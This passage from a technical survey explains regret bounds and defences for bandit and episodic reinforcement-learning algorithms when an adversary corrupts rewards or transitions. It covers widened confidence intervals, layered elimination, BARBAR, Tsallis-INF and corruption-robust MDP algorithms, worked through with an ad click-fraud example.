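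The learner therefore faces a bandit with 2^H arms, one for each string. With A = 2^H, the lower bound √(AT) from Slivkins becomes √(2^H × T). When H = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, so a million episodes allow an average of less than one try per string. If the adversary had left the labels alone, the learner would have had only 2 × 2 × 20 = 80 combinations of state, action and step to explore, and could have mapped the whole lock in at most a few hundred episodes.

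The regret depends heavily on how much the learner sees after each episode. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* derives the regret against Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step. The last two columns give the factor in front of √T for S = 10 and A = 2.

| What the learner sees after an episode | Order of regret | H = 10 | H = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
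| All rewards and all transition probabilities | √(H³ST ln A) | 83 | 666 |
| Rewards on its own path, all transition probabilities | Between √(H³SAT) and √(H³S²AT ln A) | 141 to 372 | 1,131 to 2,979 |
| Its own path only | √(A^H × ST), without powers of H and logarithms | 101 | 3.3 million |

The exponential factor arises because the learner never finds out where its other actions would have led. A system avoids it if it can reconstruct the transitions afterwards, for instance from a complete network log. Computation remains a problem even then, because an earlier hardness result rules out any polynomial-time algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when the transitions are fully adversarial.

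Markov policies are also a weaker benchmark here than in an ordinary MDP. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that when an adversary picks new transitions for every episode, the best policy has to use the episode's history.

A small example makes this plausible. Suppose there are two kinds of episode that differ in their second state and share the same third state, where each kind requires a different action. A policy that uses the second state can always choose the right action, while one that depends only on the third state cannot always do so. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, because the current state and action determine the probabilities of what follows.

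Against this stronger standard, Wang, Ji and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds that give the √((SA)^H × T) rate. For S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, the factor multiplying √T is about 3 million, compared with 101 in the table. The average regret per episode does eventually go to zero, which had been in doubt, but the bound is informative only when T is well above (SA)^H, here about 10 trillion episodes.

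These results are consistent with the budget bound of √T + C for corrupted MDPs. In the combination lock, the adversary rearranges the transitions in every episode, so C grows in proportion to T and the budget bound allows linear regret. Which bound is more useful depends on how often the adversary acts. If it corrupts 1,000 episodes out of a million, √T + C is about 2,000 (leaving out factors of H, S and A), while √(2^20 × T) exceeds a million. If it acts in every episode but H is only 5, √(2^5 × T) is about 5,700 and the budget bound is useless. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* cites a matching lower bound for regret against the true model, so C cannot be removed from the budget bound.

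The learner can also be measured against a weaker benchmark. Tian and colleagues replace the best fixed policy with the minimax value of the game, which is the average reward a player can secure even against the worst possible opponent. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark is of order T^(2/3), ignoring factors of H, S and A, and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. How useful the guarantee is depends on the opponent's power. If the opponent can always hold the learner's reward at zero, the minimax value is zero and any learner achieves it.

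### When only a few steps are vulnerable

An adversary can often reach only part of a system, such as one weak router on a network path. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* assumes that the adversary may choose the transitions freely in each episode at m particular steps, while the transitions at all other steps are fixed but unknown. The adversary may also choose all of the losses. The exponential dependence is then on m instead of H.

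The usual algorithms for adversarial losses fail here because they rely on each policy visiting each state equally often from one episode to the next. An adversary that controls a single transition can change that at will. The new method splits the probability of reaching a state s and taking action a into a stable part and a changing part:

P(s, a) = Σ over c of [ μ(s, a, c) × ρ(c) ]

Here c is a possible record of the state, action and next state at each adversarial step so far. The factor ρ(c) is the probability that the adversary's transitions produce the next states in c when the learner takes the actions in c, and it can change in every episode. The factor μ(s, a, c) covers the learner's choices and the ordinary steps, so it stays the same for a fixed policy.

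Suppose the adversary controls only whether the shop's guide leaves a visitor interested. The share of interested visitors may then change from day to day, but the probabilities of what an interested visitor does next stay the same. The algorithm optimises the stable part and estimates the effect of the changing part from the losses it observes.

Keeping a separate entry for every record c makes the cost exponential in m. The table gives the main term of each regret bound, omitting logarithms, and that term's coefficient of √T when S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10.

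| Adversarial steps and comparison | Main term | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any m steps, history-dependent policies | H × S^m × √(S × A^(m+1) × T) | 632 | 8,944 | 126,000 |
| Consecutive steps, history-dependent policies | H × √(S^(m+2) × A^(m+1) × T) | 632 | 2,828 | 12,600 |
| Consecutive steps, Markov policies | H × √(S³ × A^(m+1) × T) | 632 | 894 | 1,265 |

The table's middle row uses the bound from the paper's theorem, which is √S times larger than the one in its abstract. Every bound also includes a term H²S√(AT), which adds about 1,400 to each factor, and a term that doesn't grow with T. Even so, the bound for one or two vulnerable steps is roughly 2,000 to 10,000 times √T, compared with 3 million times √T when the adversary controls every transition.

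The algorithm behind the last row avoids the exponential growth in S by treating the adversarial steps as one block. The learner commits to a complete plan for the block before entering it. Many plans would have led to the same actions in a given episode, so one episode provides evidence about all of those plans. This approach takes a lot of computing time because the algorithm has to keep track of every possible plan. By contrast, the algorithm behind the first two rows runs in time polynomial in S^m, A^m, H and T.

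Unlike a corruption budget, this model allows unlimited tampering at the vulnerable steps. If the adversary controls even one step in every episode, C grows in proportion to T and a budget bound becomes vacuous, while the bounds in the table don't contain C. But the vulnerable steps have to be the same in every episode. An attacker that strikes at step 3 in one episode and step 7 in another counts as controlling both, and one that can strike at any step brings back the exponential dependence on H. If such an attacker strikes rarely, a budget bound is the better choice.

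The algorithm also needs the vulnerable steps as input. If only their number, m, is known, the learner can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of m steps and use EXP3 to choose among the copies. This takes 45 copies for H = 10 and m = 2, and 161,700 for H = 100 and m = 3.

Only the chosen copy receives usable feedback in an episode, so the learner must sometimes pick a copy at random to get feedback to the others. If it does this with probability x, the random picks add about xT to the regret and the errors from scarce feedback add about √(T/x). These terms are equal when x = T^(−1/3), which gives added regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before including the factors for S, A and H. The paper attributes the added regret to running separate copies and considers it unlikely to be optimal, but gives no lower bound to show whether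 it can be reduced.

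## Protecting a learner that chooses among a few actions

In a bandit with few actions, an adversary that falsifies rewards can always force a loss of order C, or AC if it sees each action before falsifying the reward. Several defences come close to these limits, but they differ in their assumptions about the adversary and the strength of their guarantees. The test case is again the two ads, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5 over a million rounds, where a competitor made a plain elimination learner lose 100,000 clicks by erasing 133.

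### Widening the confidence intervals

Suppose the platform knows that the changes total at most C. After n pulls of an action, its reported rewards add up to its true rewards plus the changes. The reported average is therefore at most C/n away from the average of the true rewards, which is probably within √(ln T / n) of the true mean. Adding the two distances gives a new width:

√(ln T / n) + C / n

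The learner then eliminates actions exactly as before. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it never drops the best action.

With C set to 133, the width after 221 showings of each ad is 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85. The better ad's average is 0 and the worse ad's is about 0.5, but the two widths add up to 1.70, which is more than the gap between the averages, so the learner keeps both ads. Once genuine clicks resume, the better ad's average climbs towards 0.6. The learner drops the worse ad after about 12,200 showings of each, for a total regret of about 1,220 clicks.

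The general bound follows the same way. Each average can be off by as much as its width, so the learner is sure to drop a worse action once the gap Delta is at least four widths. That takes on the order of ln T / Delta² + C / Delta pulls. Each pull adds Delta to the regret, so the action adds ln T / Delta + C, and all the actions together add the sum of the ln T / Delta terms plus AC. Lykouris and colleagues first stated the bound with C / Delta in place of C, which makes that term ten times larger for the two ads. Wang and colleagues prove the sharper version and show that it holds against an action-aware adversary. The C/n allowance covers any changes to the rewards the learner saw, even if the adversary chose them after seeing the learner's action.

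When the gap Delta is very small, the 1/Delta term is too large for the bound to be useful. Wang and colleagues therefore stop eliminating actions once the width shrinks to about √(A ln T / T), which is 0.005 for the two ads, and pull the surviving actions equally from then on. Any surviving action is then nearly as good as the best one, and the regret is at most of order √(AT ln T) + AC, whatever the gap.

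Even when all clicks are honest, setting C = 133 raises the regret from about 550 to about 1,010. Setting C too low is far worse, because if the corruption exceeds C, the regret may again be proportional to T. A learner set for 133 can withstand somewhat more corruption than that, since the competitor would have to erase about 600 clicks at the start to defeat it. If the competitor does so, the platform loses nearly 100,000 clicks, as it would with no defence.

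### Running several learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues' main algorithm doesn't require C as an input, but it relies on the adversary being action-blind. If the platform uses a particular elimination learner with probability 1/C in each round, that learner learns slowly but from nearly clean data, with at most C × 1/C = 1 unit of corruption on average. With probability 1 − δ, it receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3 units, which is 7.6 for δ = 0.01.

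Since C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T elimination learners, called layers, which makes 20 for a million rounds:

1. In each round, pick layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and give the small remaining probability to layer 1.
2. Let that layer pull whichever of its remaining actions it has pulled least, and update only that layer's averages. Its width is √(ln T / n) + ln T / n, leaving out smaller terms inside the logarithms.
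3. If one action's whole interval lies below another's, drop it from this layer and from every faster layer.
4. If the chosen layer has no actions left, pull one from the fastest layer that still has some.

Under step 3, when a slower layer drops an ad, the faster layers drop it too, so a slow layer can correct their mistakes. Suppose the competitor erases every click on the better ad for the first 1,290 rounds, which takes a budget of about 774. Layer 1 handles half of those rounds, shows each ad about 322 times and wrongly drops the better one. Layer 2 has shown each ad only about 161 times by then, so it keeps both. After about 62,500 rounds, layer 2 has enough uncorrupted clicks to drop the worse ad, which also removes that ad from layer 1. Layer 1 now has no ads left, so its rounds go to the better ad. The total regret is about 7,200 clicks, mostly from layer 1's mistake and the other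 layers' exploration.

The guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. It relies on the fastest layer with 2^ℓ above C, which for C = 133 is layer 8, consulted once in 256 rounds. That layer needs about 12,100 rounds of its own to tell the ads apart, or 3.1 million rounds overall. Until it finishes, the proof has to allow for the faster layers choosing the worse ad every time. In general, the wait is of order C / Delta² rounds and each may cost Delta, so C ends up multiplying 1/Delta. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

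Σ [ A × C × ln(AT/δ) + ln T ] × ln(AT/δ) / Delta(a)

where the sum runs over the worse actions a, each with its own gap Delta(a). For the two ads and C = 133, this exceeds the 100,000 clicks that the platform could lose by always showing the worse ad. The layers are also expensive on honest data, because each explores separately. Without any attack they would lose about 4,400 clicks, against 550 for a single elimination learner.

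When C is known, two layers are enough: an ordinary fast one and a slow one that the learner consults with probability 1/C. On uncorrupted data, this method's regret matches that of ordinary elimination up to constants, so it avoids the extra regret that widened intervals add even without an attack. Its regret bound under attack still contains C multiplied by 1/Delta.

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the layers to ranked lists, where a user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive item. An item can deserve third place without deserving first, so a single elimination rule would be too lenient. The algorithm therefore keeps a separate set of eliminated items for each position, and eliminates an item from position k once k other items are clearly better. However, the paper's model lets the attacker see the list before falsifying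 the click. If the list contains an item that the fast layer has already dropped, the attacker can tell that the slow layer made the list, and can save its corruption budget for such rounds. The argument that the slow layer sees a 1/C share of the corruption then no longer holds.

### Sampling every action at a rate set by its gap

Gupta and colleagues remove the multiplication by never eliminating anything. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs of increasing length and keeps an estimated gap D(i) for every action i, starting at 1. Epoch m runs as follows:

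1. Plan n(i) = λ / D(i)² pulls of each action, where λ is a constant. The epoch lasts N rounds, the sum of these numbers.
2. In each round, draw action i with probability n(i) / N.
3. At the end, let r(i) be the total reward from action i in this epoch divided by n(i), and let r* be the largest value of r(i) − D(i)/16.
4. Set the new D(i) to r* − r(i), or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

An action that looks bad still gets about λ / D(i)² pulls per epoch, which is enough to correct the estimate if it is wrong. Each epoch is roughly four times as long as the last, because the floor 2^(−m) halves and the number of planned pulls is inversely proportional to its square.

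Drawing actions at random limits how much corruption reaches each action's pulls. If an action-blind adversary makes changes totalling C_m during the N rounds of epoch m, then in expectation a share n(i)/N of that total falls on the n(i) pulls of action i. This shifts the action's average reward by C_m / N, however rarely the learner pulls it. To mislead the learner about any action, the adversary therefore has to corrupt a large part of the epoch.

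Old corruption also fades. Each epoch discards the earlier rewards and uses the earlier estimates only through the small deduction D(i)/16, so the proof can shrink the effect of one epoch's corruption by a factor of 8 with every later epoch. The number of pulls that a wrong estimate can misdirect grows by a factor of only 4. The damage from one epoch's corruption therefore halves each time, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. Each action contributes a constant multiple of C, for a clean regret of order

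AC + Σ (ln T / Delta(a)) × ln(A ln T / δ)

with probability 1 − δ. C has become additive, and the learner never needs to know it.

The table traces BARBAR on the two ads with λ = 111, chosen so that the first epoch lasts 222 rounds. The competitor erases every click on the better ad in the first two epochs, which takes a budget of about 666. Each pair of numbers lists the better ad first, and the table omits random fluctuations.

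| Epoch | Clicks on the better ad | Showings | Reported averages | New estimated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erased | 111 and 111 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 2 | Erased | 444 and 444 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.47 and 0.25 |
| 3 | Honest | 505 and 1,776 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| 4 | Honest | 7,104 and 7,104 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.063 and 0.092 |
| 5 | Honest | 28,416 and 13,061 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.031 and 0.096 |
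| 6 | Honest | 113,664 and 12,021 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.016 and 0.098 |

A budget of 133 runs out at the end of epoch 1 and has no effect, because both estimated gaps equal the minimum of 0.5, as they would after honest clicks. The longer attack makes the better ad look worse in epoch 2, so the learner shows it less in epoch 3. The 505 honest showings it still gets are enough to undo the attack's effect, except for a larger deduction from the better ad's average (0.47/16 = 0.03 instead of 0.016).

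Over a million rounds, the regret is about 4,800 clicks, almost exactly what it would be without the attack. With intervals widened for C = 666, the regret under the same attack would be about 2,900 clicks, but the platform would have to know C in advance.

The proof requires a far larger λ than 111. The published formula is 1024 × ln(8A log₂ T / δ), which is about 10,600 for the two ads with δ = 0.01. At that value, the floor would keep the two estimated gaps equal for all million rounds, so the platform would show each ad half the time and lose 50,000 clicks. Anyone using BARBAR at this scale would have to choose a smaller λ and give up the formal guarantee.

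The learner can also actually incur the factor A in the bound. Gupta and colleagues consider one action that always gives a reward of 1 and others that always give 0, with an adversary that sets the good action's rewards to 0 for one whole epoch. All the estimated gaps then drop to their minimum value, so in the next epoch the learner pulls every action about C times and loses about (A − 1) × C. They can remove the factor in special cases. For example, if the corruption is known to come only at the start, the learner can run ordinary elimination and restart it at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, even without knowing how long the corruption lasts.

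### Tsallis-INF and the self-bounding argument

Tsallis-INF, the algorithm of Zimmert and Seldin, needs neither C nor T. Like EXP3, it draws actions at random and keeps a running total L(i) of the estimated losses of every action. Both belong to a family called mirror descent. These methods choose probabilities that make the total estimated loss small, with a penalty for concentrating on one action too early. Tsallis-INF chooses the probabilities w(i) that minimise

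Σ w(i) × L(i) − (4/η) × Σ √w(i)

where η = 2/√t in round t. The solution is

w(i) = 4 / [ η × (L(i) − x) ]²

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few steps of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations numerically, are enough to find it.

EXP3's probabilities fall exponentially as an action's total loss grows, while Tsallis-INF's fall with the inverse square of that total. On honest data, a worse action's total loss exceeds the best action's by about Delta × t after t rounds. Tsallis-INF then chooses the worse action with probability roughly 1 / (Delta² × t). Multiplying this by Delta and summing over all T rounds gives regret of about ln T / Delta, the logarithmic rate. After 10,000 rounds of honest clicks, Tsallis-INF would show the worse ad about 1% of the time, while EXP3 at its usual setting would still show it about 30% of the time.

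If the competitor erases the better ad's clicks for the first 222 rounds, the probability of showing that ad drops to about 1.4%. It recovers because the estimates remain right on average, and the running totals cross again after roughly 1,100 uncorrupted rounds.

Zimmert and Seldin prove the logarithmic rate by playing two facts about regret off against each other:

1. For any losses whatever, the expected regret is at most about c × Σ √(w_t(i) / t), summed over all rounds t and all actions except the best, where c is a small constant. The worst possible probabilities turn this into the usual √(AT).
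2. On honest data, the expected regret equals Σ Delta(i) × w_t(i), because each pull of action i costs its gap.
3. Regret is twice itself minus itself. Using the first fact for the doubled part and the second for the subtracted part, it is at most the sum of 2c√(w_t(i) / t) − Delta(i) × w_t(i).
4. Each of these terms is at most c² / (Delta(i) × t), whatever the probability is. Summing over rounds gives c² × ln T / Delta(i).

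This is called the self-bounding argument because the regret limits its own size. If the learner chose bad actions often enough to reach the √T bound, the subtracted part would also be large.

Corruption weakens only the second fact. The regret on reported rewards is now at least Σ Delta(i) × w_t(i) − 2C. Write U for the sum of ln T / Delta(i) over the worse actions, and subtract only a fraction y of the second fact. The regret is then at most of order U/y + yC. For C below U the best choice is y = 1, and for larger C it is y = √(U/C). Together they give a bound of order

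U + √(UC)

The fraction y appears only in the proof, so the algorithm has nothing to tune. This bound is on regret measured with the reported rewards. Clean regret can be larger by up to 2C, so it is of order U + C, without BARBAR's factor A.

The published constants are small enough to make the bound useful. For the two ads and C = 133, it limits expected clean regret to about 1,280 clicks, or about 750 if there is no corruption. Clean regret computed from the true means is never negative, so no run can offset another, and by Markov's inequality the chance of losing 12,800 clicks or more is at most 10%. This is a much weaker assurance than a high-probability bound, where the allowed loss grows only slowly as the failure probability shrinks.

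The proof assumes that one action was strictly best before the corruption. It can leave only one action out of the first sum, and any other action tied for best has a gap of 0, so it contributes nothing to the subtracted part. Zimmert and Seldin saw no harm from ties in their experiments and conjecture that the condition is an artefact of the proof. With ties, the √(AT) bound on reported rewards still applies. The logarithmic bound requires fixed gaps but not fixed averages, so it also covers ads whose click rates all rise by the same amount at weekends.

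*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) keeps the condition but reduces the logarithms. With heavy corruption, ln T becomes roughly the logarithm of (A − 1)T / (C × Σ 1/Delta(i)). For the two ads and C = 10,000, this reduces the logarithm from 13.8 to about 2.3 and the √(UC) term from about 1,175 to 480. The argument works for any algorithm whose regret satisfies the first fact above, including an existing extension of Tsallis-INF to episodic MDPs.

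### Comparing the defences

The table gives clean regret without constants and sets the failure probability at about 1/T for the three high-probability bounds. The fourth column shows the part of each bound that contains C, for the two ads with C = 133.

| Method | Needs C | Order of regret | Part with C | Guarantee | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | Yes, or an upper limit | U + AC | 266 | High probability | Action-aware |
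| Multi-layer elimination | No | U × ln T × (1 + AC) | 507,000 | High probability | Action-blind |
| BARBAR | No | U × ln T + AC | 266 | High probability | Action-blind |
| Tsallis-INF | No | U + C | 133 | Expected, with a unique best action | Action-blind |

The last column matters most for click fraud, because the bots are action-aware. Wang and colleagues point out that defences built on random draws don't protect the learner against such an adversary. In the BARBAR example, an action-aware competitor needs to erase clicks only when the platform shows the better ad, which happens fewer than 510 times per epoch, however long the epochs are. Erasing about 1,800 clicks would suppress that ad for the whole million rounds, and the platform would lose nearly 100,000 clicks.

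Widened intervals are therefore the natural choice against bots, provided the platform can put an upper limit on C. If the false feedback is fixed without seeing the learner's choices, as with fake reviews posted on a schedule, Tsallis-INF has the smallest bound in the table and doesn't need a limit on C. BARBAR's bound has an extra logarithm, so it is useful mainly when a bound on the average isn't enough and there are many more than a million rounds.

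## Extending protection to tasks with several steps

A learner in a bandit can test any action at any time, but in a Markov decision process (MDP) it must first reach a state where the action is available, which may take a long sequence of correct choices. Elimination, which underlies two of the bandit defences, can therefore fail in an MDP even when nobody falsifies any feedback.

### A chain that defeats elimination

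In their paper on episodic MDPs, Lykouris and colleagues prove this with a chain of H states. In each state, one of the A actions leads to the next state, and the others lead to a dead end that lasts until the episode ends. The right action in the last state earns 1, and everything else earns 0.

An elimination learner picks uniformly at random among the actions it has not ruled out. To rule out an action in the first state, it needs evidence that another action there leads to more reward. It has no such evidence until it completes the whole chain once, because every shorter run earns 0.

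| Chain length H | Chance of getting through, with 2 actions | Average wait for the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 8 episodes |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 episodes |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 episodes |

If T is at most A^H / 4, the learner's expected regret is at least T/8. With 20 states and two actions, the expected loss over the first 262,144 episodes is at least 32,768 out of a possible 262,144. Better confidence intervals don't help, because as long as the last reward might also be 0, all actions might be equally good, and a learner with valid intervals can't drop any of them.

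An optimistic learner has no trouble with this chain, because its bonuses draw it to whatever it has hardly tried. Once it has learned that the wrong action in the first state leads nowhere, it takes the right one every time and starts testing actions in the second state. It only has to test 2 × 20 = 40 combinations of state and action, each a moderate number of times. (In the earlier combination lock, the adversary reshuffled the states in every episode, so the learner couldn't tell how far it had got.)

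A purely optimistic algorithm is easy to mislead, though, as the 34 changed rewards in the two-ad example showed. BARBAR and Tsallis-INF, which draw actions at random according to their estimated gaps or losses, don't carry over directly either. Lykouris and colleagues knew of no way to make this sampling work when transitions can be false, so they kept optimism and added protection to it.

### Adding the budget to the exploration bonus

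Suppose the designer allows for up to B corrupted episodes, in each of which the adversary may replace all the rewards and transitions. The simplest defence modifies a standard optimistic algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. For every state s and action a, count the number n of times it has taken a in s. Compute the average reward r̂(s, a) and the share P̂(s′ | s, a) of those times that led to s′.
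2. Set the bonus b(s, a) to 2H√(2L / n) + BH² / n, or to H if that is smaller. Here L is a logarithmic factor, about 46 for S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, a million episodes and a failure probability of 0.01.
3. Work backwards from the last step, computing r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × V̂(h+1, s′) + b(s, a) and capping it at H. The largest of these values over the actions is V̂(h, s).
4. In every state, plan to take the action with the largest value.

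Step 3 is the Bellman equation with estimates in place of the true quantities, plus a bonus. The term BH² / n is new and accounts for false records. One false record can change the reward by at most 1 and the value of the next state by at most H − 1, so it shifts the average over n records by at most H / n. The B corrupted episodes contain at most BH records, so together they shift the average by at most BH² / n.

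In the online shop, the guide's true value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. Suppose the shop has shown the guide 1,000 times and a competitor has relabelled 100 interested visitors as indifferent. The estimated value drops to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, a shift of 0.08. With B = 100 and H = 2, the allowance is 100 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.4, five times the shift this attack causes. The allowance is larger than needed here partly because it covers states that the agent can visit several times in one episode, whereas each visitor sees the first page once.

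False transitions might seem to do more damage with every step that the calculation works backwards, but they don't make the learner underestimate the best policy. Suppose V̂ is at least the true optimal value V at step h+1. Then

r̂ + Σ P̂ × V̂ + b ≥ r̂ + Σ P̂ × V + b ≥ r + Σ P × V.

The first inequality holds because estimated probabilities are never negative. The second holds because b is at least as large as the total error from r̂ and P̂ when the next states have their true values. So V̂ is also at least V at step h, and repeating the argument gives the same result for every earlier step.

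The regret comes from adding up the bonuses. On successive visits to the same state and action, BH² / n adds up to BH² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows only logarithmically. Leaving out factors of H and logarithms, Lykouris and colleagues obtain regret of order

min(√(SAT), G) + S²A + B × SA

with high probability, provided C is at most B. G is the gap complexity, which plays the role that the sum of 1/Delta terms plays in a bandit. An action's gap in a given state is the reward the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. On the shop's first page, the ad's gap is 0.24.

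The budget B adds a separate term to the regret here, as it did with widened intervals in a bandit. The argument only counts false records, so it should hold even if the adversary sees each action first. A designer who doesn't know C can set B to √(T / (SA)), which is 224 for S = 10, A = 2 and a million episodes. The regret is then still of order √(SAT), and the learner can withstand up to 224 corrupted episodes. However, allowing for those 224 episodes adds to the regret even if none are corrupted. When the gaps are large, the added regret can be much larger than the logarithmic regret the learner could otherwise have had.

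### Layers that share one episode

SUPERVISED, the main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, adapts to C without being given its value. Like the layered bandit algorithm from 2018, it runs about log₂ T learners in layers, and the slower layers correct the faster ones. Layer ℓ must tolerate about 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.

In an MDP, two layers may visit different states, so a slow layer may know nothing about the places where a fast one goes wrong. For example, a fast layer that false data have misled into showing the ad meets only indifferent visitors. A slow layer that shows the guide meets mostly interested ones, so it learns little about which offer suits indifferent visitors and can't correct the fast layer's mistakes there. Lykouris and colleagues solve this by letting a slower layer take over partway through an episode:

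1. Begin the episode in layer 1, the fastest.
2. Before every step, move from the current layer ℓ to a slower layer m with probability 2^(−(m−ℓ)) / (2mH). Otherwise stay. Never move back to a faster layer.
3. Take the action that the current layer recommends.
4. Afterwards, add the whole episode to the data of the layer that was in control at the end.

With this formula, about 82% of episodes stay in layer 1 throughout. For ℓ > 1, an episode ends up in layer ℓ with probability at most 2^(−ℓ), so a layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most one corrupted episode on average. Such a layer can also start from the states that the faster layers reach.

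The slow layers also need a way to override the fast ones. An ordinary optimistic learner stops choosing an action without establishing that it is bad. In SUPERVISED, each layer computes both a lower and an upper bound on every action's value. If an action's upper bound lies below another's lower bound, the layer removes that action from the choices of all faster layers. It recalculates these removals before every episode, so none is permanent.

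Each layer calculates its bounds in two ways and uses the tighter result:

- The local estimate uses only the layer's own episodes. Few of them are corrupted, so the bonus only needs a small allowance. For layer 8 and a failure probability of 0.01, it covers about 23 corrupted episodes.
- The global estimate uses all episodes, including the corrupted ones. The layer needs an allowance for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, 256 for layer 8, but it has far more data.

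The local estimates limit the regret of layers that are slower than they need to be. The global estimates limit how often the fast layers can repeat a mistake, because each repetition adds to the global data.

With high probability and leaving out factors of H and logarithms, the regret is of order

C × min(√(SAT), G) + S²AC + SAC².

C multiplies the first term because the tolerant layers are rarely in control. For C = 133, the fastest reliable layer is layer 8. It restricts the faster layers to actions that are plausible under its own estimates, but an action may look plausible only because layer 8 has little data on what follows. To collect that data, layer 8 has to take over at that point and stay in control to the end. The proof guarantees this only with a probability of order 1 / (CH), ignoring logarithms, so the bound on the fast layers' regret is multiplied by CH. The C² term appears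 because the global bonus already contains C before this multiplication.

With the published constants, the factor is about 116,000 for C = 133 and H = 10, so the theorem describes how regret grows with T but gives little information about regret over a million episodes. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and all gaps equal to 0.1, the logarithmic option becomes the smaller of the two only after about 60 million episodes, even without the logarithms. Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that if only the √T rate matters, the simple algorithm with B = √(T / (SA)) is at least as good. Their layered algorithm is better when the gaps are large and there is little corruption.

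### Treating every policy as an arm

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) avoid the multiplication by C in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each policy as one arm of a very large bandit problem and run a version of BARBAR on it, so a policy that looks bad because of false data can recover.

The difficulty is the number of arms. With S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10 there are 2^100 policies, about 10^30, and the learner can't try each of them. But one episode provides information about every policy that would have taken some of the same actions in the same states. The algorithm's subroutine, EstAll, takes advantage of this:

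1. Store every observed reward and next state under the state and action that produced it.
2. To evaluate a policy, piece together artificial episodes from the stored records, using each record at most once.
3. If the records for some state and action run out too often, run that policy in the real environment and store the new data.

Each real run either fills an empty store or roughly doubles one that was too small. This can happen only about log₂(H²SA / x) times for each state and action, where x is the desired accuracy. For x = 0.1, the learner needs to run on the order of 300 of the 10^30 policies, but the proof requires each run to last more than a trillion episodes.

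False transitions can prevent EstAll from finishing on time because real runs may not fill the stores as expected. This delay is itself evidence of heavy corruption, so the algorithm discards the data and restarts the subroutine. Chen and colleagues measure false rewards and false transitions separately. C_r adds up the largest change in mean reward at each step, and C_p does the same for the total absolute change in transition probabilities. If the shop's guide appears to leave nobody interested, for instance, that visitor adds 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 to C_p. Leaving out factors of S, A and H and logarithms, the clean regret is of order

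min(√T, 1 / D) + (1 + C_p) × (C_p + C_r)

where D is the difference in value between the best policy and the next best. Corruption is now additive, and if only rewards are false, the extra regret grows linearly with C_r. False transitions still contribute a squared term. An adversary could corrupt one round of estimates without delaying EstAll, and then force restart after restart while the learner keeps using the bad estimates.

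For C = 133, the squared term is about 17,700, while C√T would be 133,000 over a million episodes. Both exceed T once C is above √T, so this bound doesn't let a learner withstand more transition corruption. D can also be tiny. If a policy's only mistake lowers the reward by 0.1 in a state that 1% of episodes reach, that policy is only 0.001 worse than the best one.

This adversary is action-blind, meaning it must act before it knows which policy the learner has drawn. Chen and colleagues also consider an adversary that sees each action first. Against it, they eliminate policies permanently but widen the confidence intervals to allow for corruption of order √(HT). The regret is then of order √T + (C_r + C_p)², so even false rewards contribute a squared term.

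The main drawback of both algorithms is computing time, because they have to evaluate every policy. At a billion per second, 10^30 policies would take more than 30 trillion years. The result therefore shows that the data contain enough information for additive dependence, but the algorithms are usable only on tiny problems. Wei and colleagues later achieved √T + C without needing to know C.

### Working with visit probabilities

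Mirror-descent methods such as EXP3 tolerate arbitrary rewards in a bandit. Researchers extend them to MDPs by replacing the probability of each action with the probability of each visit. A policy's occupancy measure q(s, a) is the probability that the agent visits state s and takes action a there during an episode, assuming that each state belongs to only one step. The policy's expected reward is then simply

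Σ q(s, a) × r(s, a).

Suppose the shop shows the guide to half its visitors and the ad to the other half. Then 40% of visitors become interested and 60% are indifferent. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.4 from the ad, 0.4 × 1 from interested visitors and 0.6 × 0.2 from indifferent ones, or 0.72 in total. The learner can adjust q the way EXP3 adjusts its action probabilities, as long as q stays consistent with the transitions, which here means that the share of interested visitors must equal 0.8 times the share who see the guide.

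If the transitions are fixed, a learner can achieve regret of order HS√(AT) for any sequence of rewards, even if it has to estimate the transitions. Like EXP3, it divides each observed loss by a probability. It divides by u(s, a), an upper bound on the probability of visiting state s and taking action a, which it calculates from a confidence set of plausible transitions. Because u is at least as large as the true probability, the estimated loss is on average no larger than the true loss, so the learner doesn't undervalue good policies.

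False transitions invalidate this argument. Suppose u is 0.01 for some page and action, and in one episode the adversary sends the agent there for certain. If the loss is 1, the estimate is 1 / 0.01 = 100, although its average should be at most 1. A few such episodes can make the best policy appear to have a very high loss.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) show how to repair the method in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*. They first widen the confidence set by a term proportional to C_p / n, much as in the enlarged bonus, and use a different mirror-descent penalty called a log-barrier. The remaining error in evaluating the best policy is at most the sum over states of

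q*(s) × c_t / u(s)

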